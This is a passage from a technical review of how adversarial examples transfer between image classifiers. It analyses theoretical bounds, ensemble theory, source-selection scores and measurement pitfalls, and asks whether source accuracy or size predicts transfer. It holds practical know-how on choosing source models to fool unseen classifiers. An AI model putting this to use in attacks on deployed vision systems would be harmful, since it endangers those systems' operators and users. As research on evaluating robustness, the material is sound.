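*TRS* (2021), a study of how to train groups of models that resist transferred attacks, proved upper and lower bounds on transfer. These bounds depend on the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* adapted the lower bound to study what makes a good source model.

The bound counts a transfer only if the source and target both label the original picture correctly and both mislabel the altered one. Each of these four conditions can fail, and the probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

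probability of transfer ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂ − q − r

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the source and the target on unmodified images, and q and r are the probabilities that the attack fails on the source and the target, respectively (1 − q is the "fooling probability"). The rest of the proof uses smoothness and gradient similarity to limit r.

In simplified form, the argument starts with a perturbation that fools the source. Let D₁ be the rise in the source's loss needed for a wrong label to win, σ₁ the largest curvature of that loss and ‖ĝ‖ the length of its gradient. A curved loss can rise by up to σ₁ε²/2 more than its gradient predicts, so the perturbation must have moved the picture along the source's gradient by at least

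c₁ = (D₁ − σ₁ε²/2) / ‖ĝ‖

If the source model's loss is smooth, c₁ is large, and success on the source shows that the perturbation moved far along the gradient. If the loss curves strongly, the attack may have succeeded because of that curvature, which the target model may not share.

The next step carries this distance over to the target. If the two gradients have alignment R, the perturbation moves at least c₁ − ε√(2 − 2R) along the target's gradient. The target is certain to be fooled if that distance exceeds

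c₂ = (D₂ + σ₂ε²/2) / ‖g‖

where the symbols mean the same for the target as for the source. The curvature term now has a plus sign because the target's loss might curve downwards and cancel part of the rise.

Suppose ε is 1, the alignment is 0.98, and the target has an error rate of 5% and a c₂ of 0.55. For each of three sources, the attack fails on 1% of pictures, D₁ is 3.8, and the gradient has length 4. The sources differ in error rate and curvature.

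| Source | Error rate (%) | Curvature | c₁ | Guaranteed distance along the target's gradient | Guaranteed transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and smooth | 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 84 |
| Large and smooth | 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 89 |
| Large and strongly curved | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | none |

The large, smooth source has a better guarantee than the small one because it is more accurate. The large source with strong curvature is equally accurate, but a distance of 0.5 is less than the 0.55 that the target requires. Accuracy can therefore help while capacity hurts, but capacity has no term of its own in the formula. It does harm only if it increases the loss's curvature or makes the gradients less similar.

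Accuracy matters in the bound partly because of how the bound defines transfer, which excludes any picture that the source already mislabels. Wu and colleagues' ImageNet tests used only pictures that every model labelled correctly, so e₁ and e₂ are zero. In such a test, the bound gives a more accurate source no advantage unless its gradient or curvature is also better.

Smoothness isn't always an advantage either. According to *TRS*, attacks are guaranteed to transfer poorly between two smooth models with dissimilar gradients. If neither model's loss has much curvature, the gradient at the original image largely determines how an attack affects each model, so an attack that follows one model's gradient has little effect on the other.

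The two studies measure smoothness differently. *TRS* uses an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change anywhere, which is hard to measure in a deep network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* uses the curvature at natural images, which is measurable, but its guarantee then assumes that the loss doesn't curve more strongly between the natural image and the adversarial one. The difference matters in practice, because when *TRS* trained ensembles to resist attack, penalising gradients only at the training images gave less protection than also penalising them in the surrounding region.

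### Changing smoothness without changing size

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* trained ResNet-18 source models on CIFAR-10 using methods meant to make their loss smoother. Two of these methods add a penalty during training, one on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and the other on the gradients of the network's outputs. The table compares these two with ordinary training and SAM, using VGG-16 as the target and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

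| Training of the ResNet-18 source | Accuracy (%) | Alignment with VGG-16 | Success on VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.14 | 71.4 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 92.8 | 0.14 | 93.2 |
| Penalty on the output gradients | 94.5 | 0.19 | 91.3 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 0.20 | 94.1 |

All four networks have the same size and design. The penalty on the loss gradient made the source network 1.6 points less accurate and barely changed its alignment with VGG-16, yet transfer success rose by 22 points. Smoothness probably explains the gain, because the two penalties produced the smoothest networks in the study. Transfer can therefore improve a lot without a smaller or more accurate network.

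Gradient alignment helps explain why networks trained with CutMix were such poor sources despite their higher accuracy. CutMix lowered the ResNet-18's alignment with VGG-16 from 0.14 to 0.04. The study suggests that a network trained on altered pictures and labels learns a different task from the target's, which makes their gradients less aligned.

Changing how a large transformer is trained can also make it a better source. The study compared ordinary versions of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 with versions trained using SAM, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The SAM versions were less accurate (80.2% against 84.5% for ViT-B/16, and 73.7% against 80.7% for ViT-B/32), but they fooled all six convolutional targets more often, by 11 to 32 points. SAM may not explain the whole improvement, because the ordinary versions had also learned from a larger dataset and from strongly altered pictures, while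 the SAM versions had not. But each transformer's size stayed the same, so size can't be the only reason ordinary ViTs transfer poorly to convolutional networks.

### A theory of several sources at once

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several source models together. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such ensembles in which richer models make transfer harder to guarantee. It adapts the theory of why models that fit their training data also work on new data. The source models take the place of the training data, and the adversarial image takes the place of the trained model. In this analogy, an image that fools the source models but no others has overfitted to them.

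Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of an adversarial picture using its average loss across all the models that a training procedure could produce. The error is how far this average falls below the highest average loss that any perturbation within the size limit could cause. An error of zero means that no other picture within the limit would do better.

For a squared loss, the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

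average of (f(x) − y)² = (average of f(x) − y)² + variance of f(x)

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Suppose the correct label is +1 and three models give an adversarial image scores of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their average is −0.5, so vulnerability is 2.25, diversity is 0.67 and the average loss is 2.92. If all three had scored −0.5, the loss would be 2.25. Diversity raises the average loss and so lowers the transferability error, and they recommend ensembles that are both strong and diverse.

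But a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. If a negative score means a wrong answer, all the identical models in this example are wrong, while one of the three diverse models is right.

### What Rademacher complexity measures

To bound the transferability error, Yao and colleagues use a form of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels. In their version, a coin toss assigns each source model to one of two groups. An attacker then looks for a picture that causes a high loss on the models in one group and a low loss on those in the other. The complexity is the average score that the attacker's best picture achieves over all possible coin tosses:

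Rad = average over s of [ max over pictures of (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ · ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) ]

N is the number of source models, and sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the coin flip. If some picture can always separate the two groups, the attack has enough freedom to exploit the quirks of individual models, so its success on the source models is weak evidence that it will work on others.

If an attacker can independently set the losses of two source models, each between 0 and 1, the best scores for the four possible coin-toss outcomes are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. If the models are identical, every image gives them the same loss, so the two scores of 0.5 drop to 0 and the average is 0.25.

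For fully connected networks with L layers, Yao and colleagues prove that

Rad ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · B · T / √N

where B is the largest allowed length of a picture, counted as a vector of pixel values. T multiplies together the sizes of the layers' weights, taking the largest value in the ensemble for each layer. The limit doesn't contain the number of parameters, but T can grow very quickly with depth. If every layer has weights of size 3, going from four layers to eight makes the limit more than 100 times as large. With weights smaller than 1, additional layers can lower it. So here too, a large network is at a disadvantage only if its size comes with larger weights.

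The full bound on the transferability error is four times Rad plus a term that shrinks as the attacker adds models and grows if those models depend on each other. The second term is necessary because adding identical copies of one source model lowers Rad without giving the attacker any new information.

### Experiments with ensembles

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small classifiers on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The classifiers were fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each design with three levels of weight decay and three ways of transforming the training pictures. Attacks on a ResNet-18 became more successful as they used more source classifiers, up to 18, as the theory predicts. Diversity contributed little. It was about a tenth as large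 as the loss as attacks progressed, and about a hundredth as large as vulnerability in the CIFAR-10 test with growing ensembles.

The evidence about complexity is mixed. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, attacks worked better when the source models were trained with weaker weight decay. This is the opposite of what Demontis and colleagues found for digits, and of what a simple reading of the bound suggests. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues capped the length of each weight vector. The table shows accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a better attack.

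| Cap on weight vectors | Fully connected, 1 / 2 / 3 layers (%) | Convolutional, 1 / 2 / 3 layers (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.7 / 87.8 / 85.4 | 97.6 / 98.3 / 98.6 | 92.1 |
| 0.5 | 59.4 / 68.3 / 74.1 | 96.5 / 97.7 / 98.3 | 82.4 |
| 1.0 | 64.3 / 55.3 / 57.1 | 95.4 / 97.1 / 97.9 | 77.9 |
| 5.0 | 69.7 / 59.4 / 59.3 | 97.5 / 98.0 / 98.9 | 80.5 |

On average, a moderate cap worked best and the tightest cap worked worst. The bound doesn't predict this, because a tighter cap always lowers T. But the bound compares an attack only with the best possible attack on the same kind of model, so a network too restricted to learn the task can have a small bound and still be a poor stand-in for a ResNet-18.

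The effect of depth also depends on the cap. With a cap of 0.5, the one-layer fully connected network was the best source of the three, but with a cap of 1.0 or 5.0 it was the worst. A tight cap probably harms deeper networks more because it shrinks the signal at every layer. Among the convolutional networks, the shallower source was always better, but these attacks hardly worked and differed by at most about three points.

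On ImageNet, Yao and colleagues retrained VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a transformer called Visformer with a different loss, which reduced the size of their weights by 1% to 21%. When they attacked all three together with the basic momentum attack, success on the five targets outside the ensemble rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points. They compared the retrained networks only with the originals, so the further training or the new loss, rather than reduced complexity, could have caused these small gains.

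### Are the bounds tight enough to rank real models?

Neither bound can rank ordinary deep networks. The smoothness bound fails because their gradients aren't aligned closely enough. The ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 have an average alignment of 0.14, which makes the penalty ε√(2 − 2R) equal to 1.31ε. A perturbation can move at most ε along the source's gradient, so the guaranteed distance along the target's gradient is negative. If fooling the target requires any movement along its gradient, the bound can't guarantee a single success unless the alignment exceeds 0.5. The highest average alignment with VGG-16 in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* was 0.22, from a source trained with both SAM and the penalty on output gradients. The bound uses the lowest alignment over all pictures, which can't be higher than the average. Yet ordinary ResNet-18s fooled VGG-16 on 71.4% of pictures.

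Two strongly regularised linear digit classifiers, with a gradient alignment of 0.88, could meet the requirement. Attacks evidently transfer between deep image classifiers without such similar gradients, so a source model with a worse guarantee may still produce more transferable attacks.

Yao and colleagues' bound on transferability error is informative only with many source models. The error cannot exceed β, the largest possible loss. At 95% confidence, the bound's second term alone is at least about 9.6β/√N, even if the N sources are completely independent. This term falls below β only with 92 or more models, and with the 18 they used, it is more than twice β.

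For a single source, the bound doesn't favour simpler networks. With N = 1, Rad reduces to half the difference between the highest and lowest loss that any picture can cause. This quantity is the same for every source whose loss can take both extreme values, whether a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-152.

The quantities in the smoothness bound predict transfer much better than the bound itself. In the regressions from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, smoothness and alignment together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success, depending on the target and perturbation budget. Adding accuracy and the attack's success on the source raised this by at most five percentage points. Accuracy alone had correlations of −0.26 to 0.29 with transfer success, but the study mostly used sources with over 90% accuracy, which limits how much accuracy could matter.

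An attacker can measure a source model's smoothness directly, but not how well its gradients align with those of a hidden target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* instead compares gradients among the attacker's own models, and finds that SAM is the most reliable way to improve alignment. But its regressions use only one source architecture per dataset, so they can't show whether smoothness and alignment also explain the difference between a small source and a large one.

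## How far does the way of measuring decide the correlation?

The choice of score can change whether a small or a large source model comes out ahead. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that success rates can mislead. Adversarial images made on a source that is hard to fool can often fool the target simply because they carry more distortion, even if the source's gradient is a poor guide to the target's weaknesses. This may have happened with the VGGs in Su and colleagues' survey.

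### Scoring a source by distortion

Maho and colleagues therefore keep only the direction of each perturbation. They scale it to a standard length, which gives a direction u, and look for the smallest multiple that changes the target's answer:

d = the smallest δ for which the target mislabels x + δ · u

This distortion d is roughly the average change per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can estimate it with a few queries to the target. To judge whether a distortion is large, Maho and colleagues compare it with two other attacks on the same target. One is a white-box attack, and the other is a black-box attack that uses thousands of queries and no source model. The score of source s against target t is

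T(s, t) = Σ (d from the source − d from the black-box attack) / Σ (d from the white-box attack − d from the black-box attack)

where both sums run over all the pictures. A source that does as well as the white-box attack scores 1, and one that does only as well as the black-box attack scores 0. Here is a made-up example with three pictures:

| Attack | Distortion needed, pictures 1 / 2 / 3 | Total | Score |
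|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1 / 2 / 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Black-box with queries | 8 / 10 / 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Transfer from source A | 4 / 6 / 8 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Transfer from source B | 3 / 5 / 40 | 48 | −0.75 |

Source A scores (18 − 30) / (6 − 30) = 0.5. Source B needs less distortion than A on the first two pictures, but so much on the third that its score is below zero. With a distortion limit of 5, B would fool the target on two pictures and A on only one, so B would have the higher success rate despite its lower score.

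For a single target, the score ranks sources by their average distortion, because the two reference attacks are the same for every source. The references affect the results when researchers average scores over targets or compare targets. ConViT-tiny, a small transformer, was among the hardest targets by this score, although smaller targets were often easier to fool in the experiments that counted successful attacks.

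### Forty-eight models in all pairs

Maho and colleagues took 47 models from timm, a library of image classifiers, and added a hardened ResNet-50. They used 100 ImageNet pictures that all 48 models labelled correctly. For each picture, they ran four white-box attacks and three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries each, and kept the smallest distortion of each kind as the reference. Their main transfer attack was DI, which randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient.

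Most source-target pairs scored below zero. To fool CoatLite-small, a compact transformer, on half the images, the white-box attack needed a distortion of 0.19 and the black-box attack needed 9.7. A source picked at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

Maho and colleagues then excluded sources from the target's own family, leaving about 45 candidates per target. With DI, a random source scored −0.16 on average. The best choice scored 0.52, but this appears to require a different source for each picture. The best single source for a target scored below 0.5.

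A few models were consistently good or bad sources. Adversarial examples from PiT-small-distilled, a vision transformer with about 24 million parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of about 82%, transferred well to every target. DPN-68b, a convolutional network with about 13 million parameters and an accuracy of about 79%, was always a poor source. The better source is both larger and more accurate, which fits the rule of picking an accurate model but contradicts the rule of picking a small one.

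Two extreme models out of 48 are weak evidence for either rule, and these two also differ in design and training. Maho and colleagues show two pictures with their best sources, PiT-small-distilled for one and a distilled ResNet for the other. Distilled networks are trained partly to match another network's outputs, and this might be what helps. Two pictures are too few to tell, but comparing each distilled model with its ordinary version would be a simple test.

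### A benchmark for accuracy and size to beat

Maho and colleagues test two criteria for choosing a source, neither of which is accuracy or size. Their results show how well a useful predictor should perform.

The first is similarity. The attacker sends 200 ordinary pictures to the target and measures how closely its answers match those of each candidate source. The second is trial transfer, which needs no such queries. The attacker makes an adversarial picture on each candidate and measures how much distortion it needs to fool the attacker's other models. Multiplying the two gives a combined score, called FiT:

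FiT = similarity of source and target × (1 / average distortion needed on the attacker's own models)

A source with a similarity of 0.6 and an average distortion of 5 gets 0.12. Another with a similarity of 0.9 and an average distortion of 10 gets 0.09, so the attacker would choose the first.

The table shows the average scores for DI and two other transfer attacks, TAIG and DWP. TAIG uses gradients accumulated along a path of images, and DWP attacks versions of the source model with some of the weights removed.

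| How the attacker chooses the source | Preliminary queries to the target | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Similarity | 200 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Trial transfer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Both (FiT) | 200 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best possible choice | – | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

With DI, choosing a model by similarity closes half the gap between a random choice and the best possible one, and choosing by trial transfer closes almost four fifths of it. Adding similarity to trial transfer helps very little, so an attacker who owns several models hardly needs to query the target before choosing among them.

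Choosing a source by its accuracy or size also requires no queries, so such a rule would have to beat trial transfer's 0.38. That is demanding because trial transfer can pick a new source for every picture, whereas the most accurate model in a catalogue is always the same one. Similarity, at 0.18, is a fairer comparison in this respect because it also picks one source per target.

Another rule, labelled only "ASR" (attack success rate) in the results, scored −0.21 with DI, slightly worse than choosing at random. It probably picks the source whose examples most often fool the attacker's other models. If so, the source with the highest success rate in trials can be a poor choice when distortion matters.

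Attackers can also use several sources instead of choosing one. With DI, three random sources attacked together scored 0.43, slightly more than the single source that FiT selected. The three sources also scored higher with TAIG (0.40 against 0.27) but lower with DWP (0.02 against 0.12).

### Which pictures count

Accuracy can also seem to improve transfer because of how researchers count successes. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) point out in *TREND* that an accurate source yields more adversarial examples because it labels more pictures correctly to begin with. Suppose the target labels all 10,000 pictures in a test correctly. One source is 95% accurate and another 70%, and half of each source's adversarial examples transfer. The first source then has 4,750 successes and the second 3,500. Dividing by 10,000 gives 47.5% and 35%, which looks like an effect of accuracy, but dividing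 by the number of pictures attacked (9,500 and 7,000) gives 50% for both.

To avoid this, Ravikumar and colleagues use only pictures that both the source and the target label correctly, and calculate

transferability = examples that also fool the target / examples that fool the source

The denominator creates a different problem when an attack often fails on the source. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten copies of each of several CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting weights, then used PGD examples made on each copy to attack the others. The table shows two of these networks, a VGG-11 and a version with batch normalisation, both trained with the Adam optimiser. Another attack fooled each source on about 8,300 pictures, so at least that many pictures were available.

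| Network | Accuracy (%) | Examples that fooled the source | Examples that also fooled the target | Share of successes on the source (%) | Share of available pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 87.7 | 3,288 | 1,681 | 52 | 20 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 87.2 | 8,287 | 4,068 | 49 | 49 |

The two networks score about equally on the first percentage, with the plain VGG-11 slightly ahead. On the second, the plain VGG-11's examples transfer less than half as often as the other network's. An attacker who can test each example on the source and discard the failures might prefer the first measure, but one who has to fool the target on a particular picture needs the second.

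Comparing models only on pictures that they all label correctly removes the direct effect of accuracy on the count of successful attacks, but the choice of pictures then depends on the weakest models. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, compared seven models, including AlexNet and SqueezeNet, and only 38% of ImageNet's validation pictures qualified. Those pictures are easier to classify, so adding one poor classifier to a study can lower the success rates of all the others. If each pair of models has its own set of pictures instead, pairs with a weak source are tested on easier pictures than pairs with a strong one, which probably makes the weak source look worse.

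Ordinary mistakes by the target can also be counted as successful attacks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks with medical images and concluded that success is largely independent of the size of the perturbation. The transfer success rate between convolutional networks ranged only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255.

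A simpler explanation is that the networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, not on the medical images. Three of the four datasets have five, seven and nine classes, so a network guessing at random would be wrong on 80% to 89% of those images even without an attack. Curl and colleagues count every wrong answer after the attack as a success, so most of their successes may be mistakes the networks would have made anyway.

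If all the sources attack the same target with the same pictures, such mistakes raise every source's rate and shrink the gaps between the rates, but mostly don't change their order. A false correlation with accuracy is more likely when the pictures differ from source to source.

### Larger changes and different attacks

Ravikumar and colleagues' results also show that the choice of attack can reverse a correlation. The attacker can keep running C&W after it fools the source, until the source gives its wrong answer with high confidence. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, requiring high confidence raised transfer from 3.9% to 82.9% and the average perturbation length from 0.18 to 0.99. The next table compares this high-confidence C&W with PGD at a budget of 8/255. All the networks were trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the attacks made on each were tested on copies of the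 same network.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | PGD success (%) | PGD perturbation length | C&W success (%) | C&W perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 1.41 | 82.9 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 89.9 | 83.0 | 1.51 | 86.8 | 1.04 |
| VGG-11 | 88.6 | 58.6 | 1.57 | 95.1 | 1.19 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and success is 1 with PGD and −1 with C&W. The less accurate networks needed larger perturbations for C&W, which probably explains part of the reversal. But the comparison covers only three networks, and the target changes along with the source. The reversal disappears on CIFAR-100 and for networks trained with Adam, where ResNet-18 was best with both attacks.

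Setting the same limit per pixel doesn't fully equalise distortion either. If PGD changed every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full limit, the perturbation would have a length of 1.74. The actual averages range from 1.41 for ResNet-18 to 1.57 for VGG-11, a difference of about 11%.

(In these experiments, VGG networks were also good sources for other architectures, including on ImageNet at the same budget of 8/255, so large budgets are a less likely explanation for the disagreement over VGGs.)

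Which attack works best depends on the amount of distortion. Maho and colleagues found that ordinary white-box attacks such as DeepFool beat DI on pictures that needed little distortion, but DI did much better on the others. The best source model also varied by picture. With many candidates, the best model overall was the best for only about 60% of pictures.

At large perturbation budgets, some pictures can fool a classifier without any adversarial direction. Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes to their 19,025 pictures, with a limit of 38 brightness levels, and about half of the pictures fooled at least one of the seven models. Adversarial examples made from these fragile pictures transferred much more often than those made from the rest. A study could check for this by adding random noise of the same size and subtracting the resulting error rate from each source's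 success rate.

### How much of a difference is chance?

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* compared adversarial examples made on two source networks. The sources and targets were all VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and differed only in their random starting weights. When two examples were made from the same picture with the same settings, one on each source, they either both fooled a target or both failed in 80% of cases. After the paper excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

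The paper concludes that an attacker can't predict whether a particular adversarial picture will fool a particular target. Average success rates may still be predictable. Two sources can succeed on different pictures and still have the same overall rate, as long as the number of pictures on which only one succeeds is the same for each.

Ravikumar and colleagues found that PGD's success rate varied little across the 90 ordered pairs of their ten ResNet-18s, averaging 89.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. For the plain VGG-11 trained with Adam, the standard deviation was 4.3 points.

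The two studies' attacks probably account for much of the difference. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* used an attack that moves along the source's decision boundary, so its examples are only just on the wrong side, where a small shift in the target's boundary can decide whether they fool the target. PGD keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the source. DeepFool also stops near the boundary, and in Ravikumar and colleagues' experiments it succeeded on an average of 5.5% of pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Relative to the average, that variation is much larger than PGD's.

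These figures give a rough idea of which gaps between sources are larger than chance would produce. ResNet-20 led the deeper ResNets by 6 to 8 points in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which is more than random starting weights would usually produce if the standard deviation were one or two points. Random starting weights could easily produce the gaps of one or two points between their DenseNets. But Wu and colleagues used FGSM, and success rates may vary more between different designs than between copies of one design.

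Training choices can produce much larger differences without changing a network's size. When the targets were SGD-trained copies of VGG-11 with batch normalisation, PGD examples succeeded 83.0% of the time if the source was also trained with SGD, but 50.4% if it was trained with Adam, which made it 2.7 points less accurate. For ResNet-18, the Adam version was the better source, by 95.3% to 89.9%, although the two versions' accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

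The measured success rate also varies by chance with the pictures sampled. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the success rate between two models could differ by up to 12.5% depending on which 1,000 pictures they drew. That is an extreme case. With a true success rate of 50%, the standard error for 1,000 pictures is 1.6 points, so one would expect a gap of about 12.5 points between the highest and lowest rates in ten thousand draws. This variation matters mainly when comparing rates from different studies, because it affects sources tested on the same pictures in much the same way.

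### Forty-eight models are not forty-eight data points

Maho and colleagues' experiment has 2,304 combinations of source and target, but the models come from only 15 families, whose members tend to behave alike. For families of equal size, a standard approximation gives the effective number of independent models:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per family, and r is the correlation between models in the same family. For 48 models with about 3.2 per family, and assuming r is 0.8, the effective number of models is about 17.

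How strong a correlation must be to reach significance depends on what the researchers treat as an independent data point. If a study treated all 2,304 combinations as independent, a correlation of only 0.04 between source accuracy and transfer would be significant at the usual 5% level. With 48 independent sources, the correlation would have to exceed 0.28, and with 17, about 0.48. A correlation of 0.3 could therefore count as overwhelming evidence in the first case, borderline evidence in the second and hardly any in the third.

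### What recent benchmarks measure

Much recent work compares attacks while keeping the source model fixed. For example, the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses a single ResNet-50 as its default source. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but measuring how transferability correlates with accuracy or size requires sources that differ in accuracy or size. The ranking of attacks might also change with another source.

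Two details of the scoring affect the averages. The benchmark averages over 13 models, including the source ResNet-50, so white-box success counts towards the result. FGSM leads the basic iterative attack by 2.6 points on this average, but by 7 points without the ResNet-50. The benchmark also doesn't subtract mistakes that the targets make without an attack. Its hardened target gets about 40% of pictures wrong under almost every attack, including the weakest, so it would probably get most of those pictures wrong without an attack.

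Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) criticised the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They used 500 pictures that every model in a comparison labelled correctly. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks on an average of 6.2% of pictures, while those made on a hardened Swin-B fooled the same three on 78.3%. Of the six specialised attacks they ran on the ResNet-50, the best, OPS, reached 71.9%.

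Changing the source can therefore matter more than replacing basic PGD with a purpose-built attack. Swin-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its hardening is a more likely reason for the difference than its size. Also, the easiest of the three targets to fool was an ordinary Swin-B.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that large budgets produce high success rates because the distortion damages the picture, not because the models share weaknesses. But in their own results, the ResNet-50's examples had the same 16/255 limit and rarely fooled anything, so a large budget isn't enough by itself and the pattern of the change must matter too. A perturbation from a hardened model may disturb the shapes in a picture more than one from an ordinary model, but they don't test random noise of the same size on these targets, so their experiment can't separate the effect of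 damage to the picture from that of shared weaknesses.

They recommend a budget of 4/255 as the main test. At that budget, the best attack from the ResNet-50 succeeded on only 14.3% of pictures, and PGD on 2.8%. Such low rates make false successes less likely but also make it hard to compare sources. With 500 pictures and a success rate of 3%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a source would need to do almost twice as well as another before the difference was clear. At 16/255, however, OPS from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, succeeded on 95.5% of pictures, which leaves little room for any other source to do better.

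White-box success rates vary greatly between hardened targets, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide each transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. At 4/255, PGD examples from a hardened ResNet-50 fooled a hardened ViT-B on 8.4% of pictures and a hardened ConvNeXt-B on 1.4%, a ratio of six to one. White-box attacks succeeded on 42.0% of pictures for the ViT-B and 14.2% for the ConvNeXt-B, so the adjusted figures are 0.20 and 0.10, a ratio of two to one. Like Maho and colleagues' score, this adjustment can't change how the sources rank against one target, but it can change how they rank on average across several.

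The two 2026 studies also show why success rates from different papers are hard to combine. Both ran several of the same attacks from a ResNet-50 at 16/255, with the same software and apparently the same collection of pictures. These are their success rates on two transformers:

| Attack | ViT, February (%) | ViT-B, July (%) | Swin, February (%) | Swin-B, July (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 43.7 | 16.2 | 83.2 | 33.4 |
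| BFA | 52.7 | 30.6 | 82.3 | 52.2 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 33.8 | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 65.0 | 96.3 | 67.2 |

The July rates are 22 to 50 points lower. Excluding pictures that the targets already mislabelled would lower the rates somewhat, but probably not by that much. The February targets may be smaller or differently trained versions of the same designs. The gaps are larger than most differences between small and large sources in the same family, so a correlation calculated from success rates in separate papers could easily reflect differences in method instead of the sources' accuracy or size.
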